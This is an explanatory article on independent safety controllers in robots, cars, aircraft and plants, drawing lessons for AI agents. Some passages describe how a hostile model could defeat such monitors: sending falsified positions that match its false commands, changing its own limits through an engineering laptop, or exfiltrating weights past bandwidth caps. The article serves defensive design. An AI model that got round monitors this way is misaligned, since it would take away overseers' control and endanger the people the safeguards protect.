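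The examples in the table come from ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which was updated in February 2025. The 2011 edition required level d for all safety functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the new edition gives each function its own default level, and that designers must do a more thorough risk assessment if they want to deviate from it. The emergency stop has a lower default than the protective stop, presumably because it is a backup that needs a person to press a button, while a protective stop responds automatically to a device such as a light barrier. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a robot maker's account, says that the number of required functions also rose from a few to more than 20, and that every manufacturer has gaps to close.

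ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) applies only to workplaces that exclude the public and whose operators are working adults. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. Wheeled warehouse robots fall under a separate standard for driverless trucks, which follows the same approach.

SafeMove, the Swiss company ABB's safety system for robot arms, is a typical separate safety controller. It monitors the position and speed of each joint and the position, speed and orientation of the tool, and on some robots also the tool's force. If a value leaves its permitted range, SafeMove stops the robot or sends a warning signal to other equipment. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025) gives its rating as level d with a category 3 structure, which means no single fault may disable the safety function. The Swedish research institute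 RISE and the American testing company UL have certified it. The Danish company Universal Robots reports the same level and category for its robots' safety functions, which the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified.

SafeMove makes two kinds of comparison:

1. The robot's main computer calculates where each motor should be. It sends this value to the motor drives and, at the same time, to the safety controller.
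2. The drives measure where each motor really is and report that to the safety controller.
3. The safety controller compares the two values. If they differ by more than the normal lag, something in the drive system is wrong.
4. The safety controller also compares the robot's position and speed with limits that an authorised person has set. Two processors do these calculations in parallel.

The measured position reaches the safety controller through the main computer. This is acceptable for protection against faults, because a fault that corrupts either the measured position or the command will normally make the two disagree. The arrangement would be much weaker if the main computer ran a hostile model. The model could report a false position that agrees with its false commands, unless the measurements carry protection that the main computer can't forge. A category 3 rating concerns single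 faults, so it doesn't cover a model that falsifies both values consistently.

ABB's SafeMove doesn't detect people. ABB describes it as one component of a robot cell that normally also has light barriers or similar equipment to detect the operator. SafeMove starts braking only after the robot has entered a forbidden zone, so whoever draws the zones has to allow for the stopping distance. ABB requires customers to test every installed robot and then lock its configuration, and warns that nobody can rely on an untested configuration for personal safety. A level d certificate is therefore very little evidence that a particular installed robot has the right limits.

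### Safety islands in vehicle computers

Carmakers use their own scale, from ASIL A to ASIL D, where D is the strictest. A modern driving computer is too large and complicated to develop entirely to level D, so chip designers reserve a small part of the chip for the most critical work.

NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes a separate safety controller in the company's Orin chip. The island contains four pairs of processor cores. The two cores in each pair execute the same instructions in lockstep, and a circuit compares their results, so an error in one core shows up as a difference. The island has its own clock and voltage supply, and firewalls block access from the rest of the chip. NVIDIA developed the island to meet ASIL D for both design mistakes and random hardware faults.

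The island is on the same piece of silicon as the main processors, and it has no permanent memory of its own, so the main chip's start-up software loads its programs. A single fault could therefore disable both the island and the main processors. The newer DRIVE AGX Thor platform adds another layer outside the chip with a separate microcontroller made by Infineon. According to NVIDIA's *Error Reporting*, the island collects reports of hardware and software errors, identifies the critical ones, and passes them on through a data connection and a dedicated error wire.

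These reports cover hardware faults rather than driving mistakes. If the neural network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow while every circuit works, there may be no error to report. A carmaker can add its own checks on the car's behaviour. The island can process around 10 billion instructions per second, which is ample for comparing distances and speeds but not enough to run a second copy of a large driving network in real time. The carmaker or its supplier must also write the program that decides which errors are critical, because NVIDIA supplies only a placeholder.

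The published levels need careful reading for the same reason. For IGX Thor, the related platform for robots, NVIDIA gives SIL 2 for random hardware faults in the chip as a whole and SIL 3 for the island. These levels apply to components, so the customer still needs certification for the finished machine, where a well-made island might be running a badly chosen rule.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

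Aviation engineers call their version of the pattern run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM codified it in F3269, a standard practice first issued in 2017 and revised in 2021. F3269 uses the Simplex structure, with a "complex function", which may be a neural network, as the advanced controller and a simpler recovery function as the fallback.

The F-16 fighter has a separate safety controller to prevent crashes into the ground, the leading cause of deaths in that aircraft. It predicts the flight path, compares it with the terrain and, if a collision is coming, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It can do this even if the pilot has lost consciousness in a hard turn. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, by contrast, alerts the pilots to another aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre, but leaves them to fly it.

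The best-known case involving learned controllers is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 flown by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The X-62A can imitate the handling of other aircraft, so it needed protection from unsafe commands by experimental software long before anyone installed a neural network.

That protection is part of the VISTA Simulation System (VSS), the equipment that lets the aircraft imitate others. The Air Current reports that the system's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. In 2022, the Air Force upgraded the computers to run machine-learning models but left the trips unchanged. It could therefore replace the learned controller between flights without showing again that the limits worked.

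*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study for a planned test of a neural network flying in formation, shows how such protection can be layered. The experiment has its own run-time assurance to prevent collisions, the VSS trips act as a second switch behind it, and a human safety pilot is the last line of defence. The flight rules keep the aircraft far enough apart for that pilot to recover.

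Learned controllers first flew the X-62A in late 2022. DARPA (2023), the US military research agency that ran the programme, reported no major problems over several flights, but some differences from the simulations. The weapons and opponents in those flights were simulated. In September 2023, the aircraft fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. If that was their closing speed, aircraft flying straight at each other would have collided in just over a second. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, later flew in the X-62A, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at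 Edwards AFB*.

A flight without intervention is good evidence about the controller that day, but it doesn't test the safety limits. The more useful evidence for separate safety processors comes from Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot. He told The Air Current that every one of these tests counted as low risk, no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally, while also calling the learned controllers "completely unproven robots". The safety trips, the safety pilot and the controlled airspace made it reasonable to fly software that nobody could certify.

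Gray also described how, after a trip fires, the situation still seems to get worse for a moment before it slowly improves. A trip also ends the manoeuvre. This hardly matters in a test flight, but a delivery drone that gave up its task at every limit would be useless, and it has no safety pilot to take over.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the same aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with a recovery manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly. Many times a second, it simulates what would happen if the recovery began now. For example, suppose the aircraft is diving 500 m above its permitted floor, and the simulated recovery loses 380 m before the aircraft is level. The margin is then 120 m. As the margin shrinks, a number λ rises from 0 to 1:

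command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command.

If the pilot asks for the nose to drop by 2 degrees per second, the recovery would raise it by 6, and λ is 0.25, the result is

0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 = 0,

so the nose stays where it is. Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot notices nothing. The recovery has to end in a condition that engineers already know to be safe, such as level flight, or the margin would only postpone the problem. The calculation also depends on a good model of how the aircraft moves.

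In 14 test scenarios over five flights, Guardrails kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, acceleration and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is a more demanding test than most safety controllers get, though the pilot could use only the control stick and could not alter the software. Fourteen successes are also limited evidence of reliability, since a controller with an independent 19% chance of failing each test would still pass all 14 about once in 20 tries. Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails for AI controllers as well, but a human flew all of these tests.

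### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, with a metal target and filter in its path. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if these parts were in the wrong position. On the Therac-25, AECL left much of this protection to software.

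In two accidents at a Texas hospital, the operator quickly corrected the treatment type at the keyboard, and part of the program did not register the change. One patient, who should have received 180 rads, probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. A later accident in Washington State happened because the software skipped a check of the machine's position whenever a counter returned to zero, which it did on every 256th pass.

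The Therac-20's software contained the same keyboard error, but there it only blew fuses, because hardware interlocks stopped the beam. Its years of safe operation were therefore weak evidence that the software was safe, yet AECL left those interlocks out of the Therac-25. AECL's 1983 safety analysis also excluded software errors. It estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. AECL eventually added independent hardware protection.

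A team whose safety processor appears to have refused nothing for a year could easily make the mistake of removing it to save money. The main model may have become reliable, or the processor may have been stopping rare errors that nobody examined. The team would need to check what the processor had refused before removing it.

### Triton: the engineering connection

Chemical plants have safety controllers that are separate from the systems running the process and shut the plant down if, for instance, the pressure gets too high. In 2017, attackers reached such controllers at a plant in Saudi Arabia. FireEye, the security company that investigated, described the attack that December in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"*.

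The attackers first gained control of an engineering workstation, a computer that staff used to program the safety controllers. The controllers ran on separate hardware and met demanding safety standards, but the attackers could still send them new instructions because the workstation was designed to reprogram them.

The attack was discovered by accident. Some of the controllers detected a disagreement between their redundant processors, went into their safe state and shut the plant down, which led the owner to investigate. FireEye thought the attackers were probably preparing to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown unintentionally. Engineers had designed the redundancy to catch random faults, so it would be unwise to rely on it to catch intruders.

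These controllers had a physical key switch that blocked reprogramming unless turned to the programming position, and FireEye advised operators not to leave it there outside planned work. Unlike a signature check alone, such a switch requires a person to walk to the cabinet before the controller can be reprogrammed. It gives no protection if staff leave the key in the programming position to avoid that walk.

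For an AI system, the comparable route is the laptop that a technician uses to update the safety processor. If that laptop also runs a coding agent with permission to execute commands, the model may have a way to change its own limits that diagrams of the robot don't show.

### Tempe: two systems, one disabled

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

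Uber's self-driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in that time.

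The Volvo had its own emergency braking, developed by a different company and independent of Uber's software. Uber disabled it whenever the computer was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and partly because the car had no way to resolve conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

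The human operator was supposed to be the safeguard instead, but was looking at a phone. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier. Investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

Uber's reasons for disabling the Volvo system were understandable, since two systems that brake independently can be dangerous. The company could have solved this by always giving the emergency system priority. After the crash, it kept Volvo's braking active. Anyone adding a safety processor to an AI system will face a similar conflict and should decide which system has priority before the first test, because under time pressure the easiest solution is to switch one of them off.

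### Guards that get in the way

Most safeguards fail in less dramatic ways, such as when workers bypass them. HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, surveyed workplace safety specialists about protective devices on metalworking machines. In its 2006 report, the specialists estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the devices, either temporarily or permanently. The report linked roughly a quarter of machine accidents to bypassing. These figures are estimates, not inspection results, but the specialists had little reason to exaggerate because their job is to prevent bypassing.

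People usually bypass a machine's guard to get their work done. Suppose a machine takes 20 seconds to restart each time someone opens its guard, and a worker clears 60 jams per shift. The restarts take 20 minutes per shift, and the worker can avoid them by taping a magnet over the guard's sensor. Some machines give workers a stronger reason to bypass the guard, because nobody can adjust or repair them with it closed.

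Stricter rules and better locks only partly solve the problem of workers defeating interlocks. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, requires designers to look for reasons someone might defeat an interlock and to remove those reasons where they can. For example, a machine with a slow, supervised mode for clearing jams gives workers less reason to defeat the interlock with a magnet.

People who use software agents face the same temptation. A programmer whose agent asks for approval 60 times a day may switch the requests off. The designer of a safety processor should therefore measure how much legitimate work the processor blocks and treat a high figure as a safety problem.

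### What carries over to language models and agents

Some chip engineers support the approach. Raik Brinkmann, then head of the verification company OneSpin, told Semiconductor Engineering that the best way to control AI was to use a second system as a safety control, as in functional safety, the discipline behind the standards above. He said this would only reduce the risks, because he thought AI was too complex to control fully.

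A robot arm is unusually easy to make safe with a separate controller. The controller limits a few quantities that sensors can measure, such as speed, position and force. The arm also has a safe state, because it is rarely dangerous when it stands still. A software agent often lacks both advantages. Its most important limits tend to concern the meaning of its actions, which sensors can't measure, and stopping it halfway through a task can do damage.

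Industrial safety levels also assume that failures are accidental. Feng and colleagues describe the traditional division, in which safety deals with random faults and unintended interactions, and security deals with deliberate attacks. Engineers can estimate that a relay will fail dangerously once every million hours through wear, but they have no such rate for an attacker who studies the relay. Triton's attackers did not need to wait for a component to fail. The newer robot standard and recent guidance on functional safety for AI bring the two fields closer together, but most controllers now in use come from the older tradition. They were never tested against an opponent like an AI model with the skills of a good security researcher.

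The best reply to this objection is that most harm from an AI system still requires it to act outside the computer. It needs the motors to injure someone with the robot, and a network connection to attack another company. There is often something simple to measure at those points, even if the model's plans are incomprehensible.

How well a rate limit works depends on the harm. If a safety processor limits outgoing traffic to 1 gigabyte a day, an agent would need 1,000 days to copy a 1-terabyte file of model weights out of a data centre, which gives a security team time to notice. Anthropic announced controls on outgoing bandwidth for this purpose in 2025. The same limit does not protect a 20-character password, which fits into the first message. A cap of €500 a day on payments prevents a single disastrous transfer, but an agent could still lose €15,000 in a month.

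The port argument is therefore strong for harms that require a lot of force, data, money or computing time, but weak for harms that fit into a small, ordinary-looking message, such as a leaked secret, bad medical advice or a command that another machine will carry out. An operator can sort a system's possible harms into these two groups before buying any hardware. Decades of industrial experience apply quite directly to the first group. For the second, the safety processor can at most restrict who receives the message.

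The working practices of industrial safety apply to AI better than its numbers do. ABB's customers test each installation, lock the settings and test again after changes. AI developers update models and tools far more often than a factory replaces a robot, so they would have to automate much of this testing. Otherwise, the safety processor will soon be enforcing rules written for an earlier version of the system.

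### The EU Machinery Regulation

Safety components that learn will soon be a special case in European law. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Some guides still give the original date of 14 January, which the EU corrected in 2023. The 2025 robot standards gained official recognition under the old Directive on 7 September 2026, as IBF Solutions notes, a few months before the Regulation replaces it.

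The Regulation requires an independent body, approved for the purpose by an EU country, to take part in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to provide a safety function. The manufacturer can't certify these components alone, even by following a recognised standard. The same rules apply when such systems are built into a machine rather than sold separately.

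The technical requirements cover several of the weaknesses described above:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if that could create a hazard.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders where the risks call for it.
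- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

If a neural network chooses the warehouse robot's route and a conventional safety processor enforces the speed limit, the special assessment for learning safety components doesn't apply, because the network provides no safety function. The assessment may well apply if a network recognises people and decides when the robot must stop. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to keep the safety processor simple, which Anderson recommended in 1972 for other reasons.

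The Regulation is less clear about a network that finished learning before the robot left the factory, because it doesn't define "self-evolving". A manufacturer could argue that a network with fixed weights no longer evolves. That reading would exempt many of the learned safety functions likely to reach the market, although such a network is just as hard to verify as one that is still learning.
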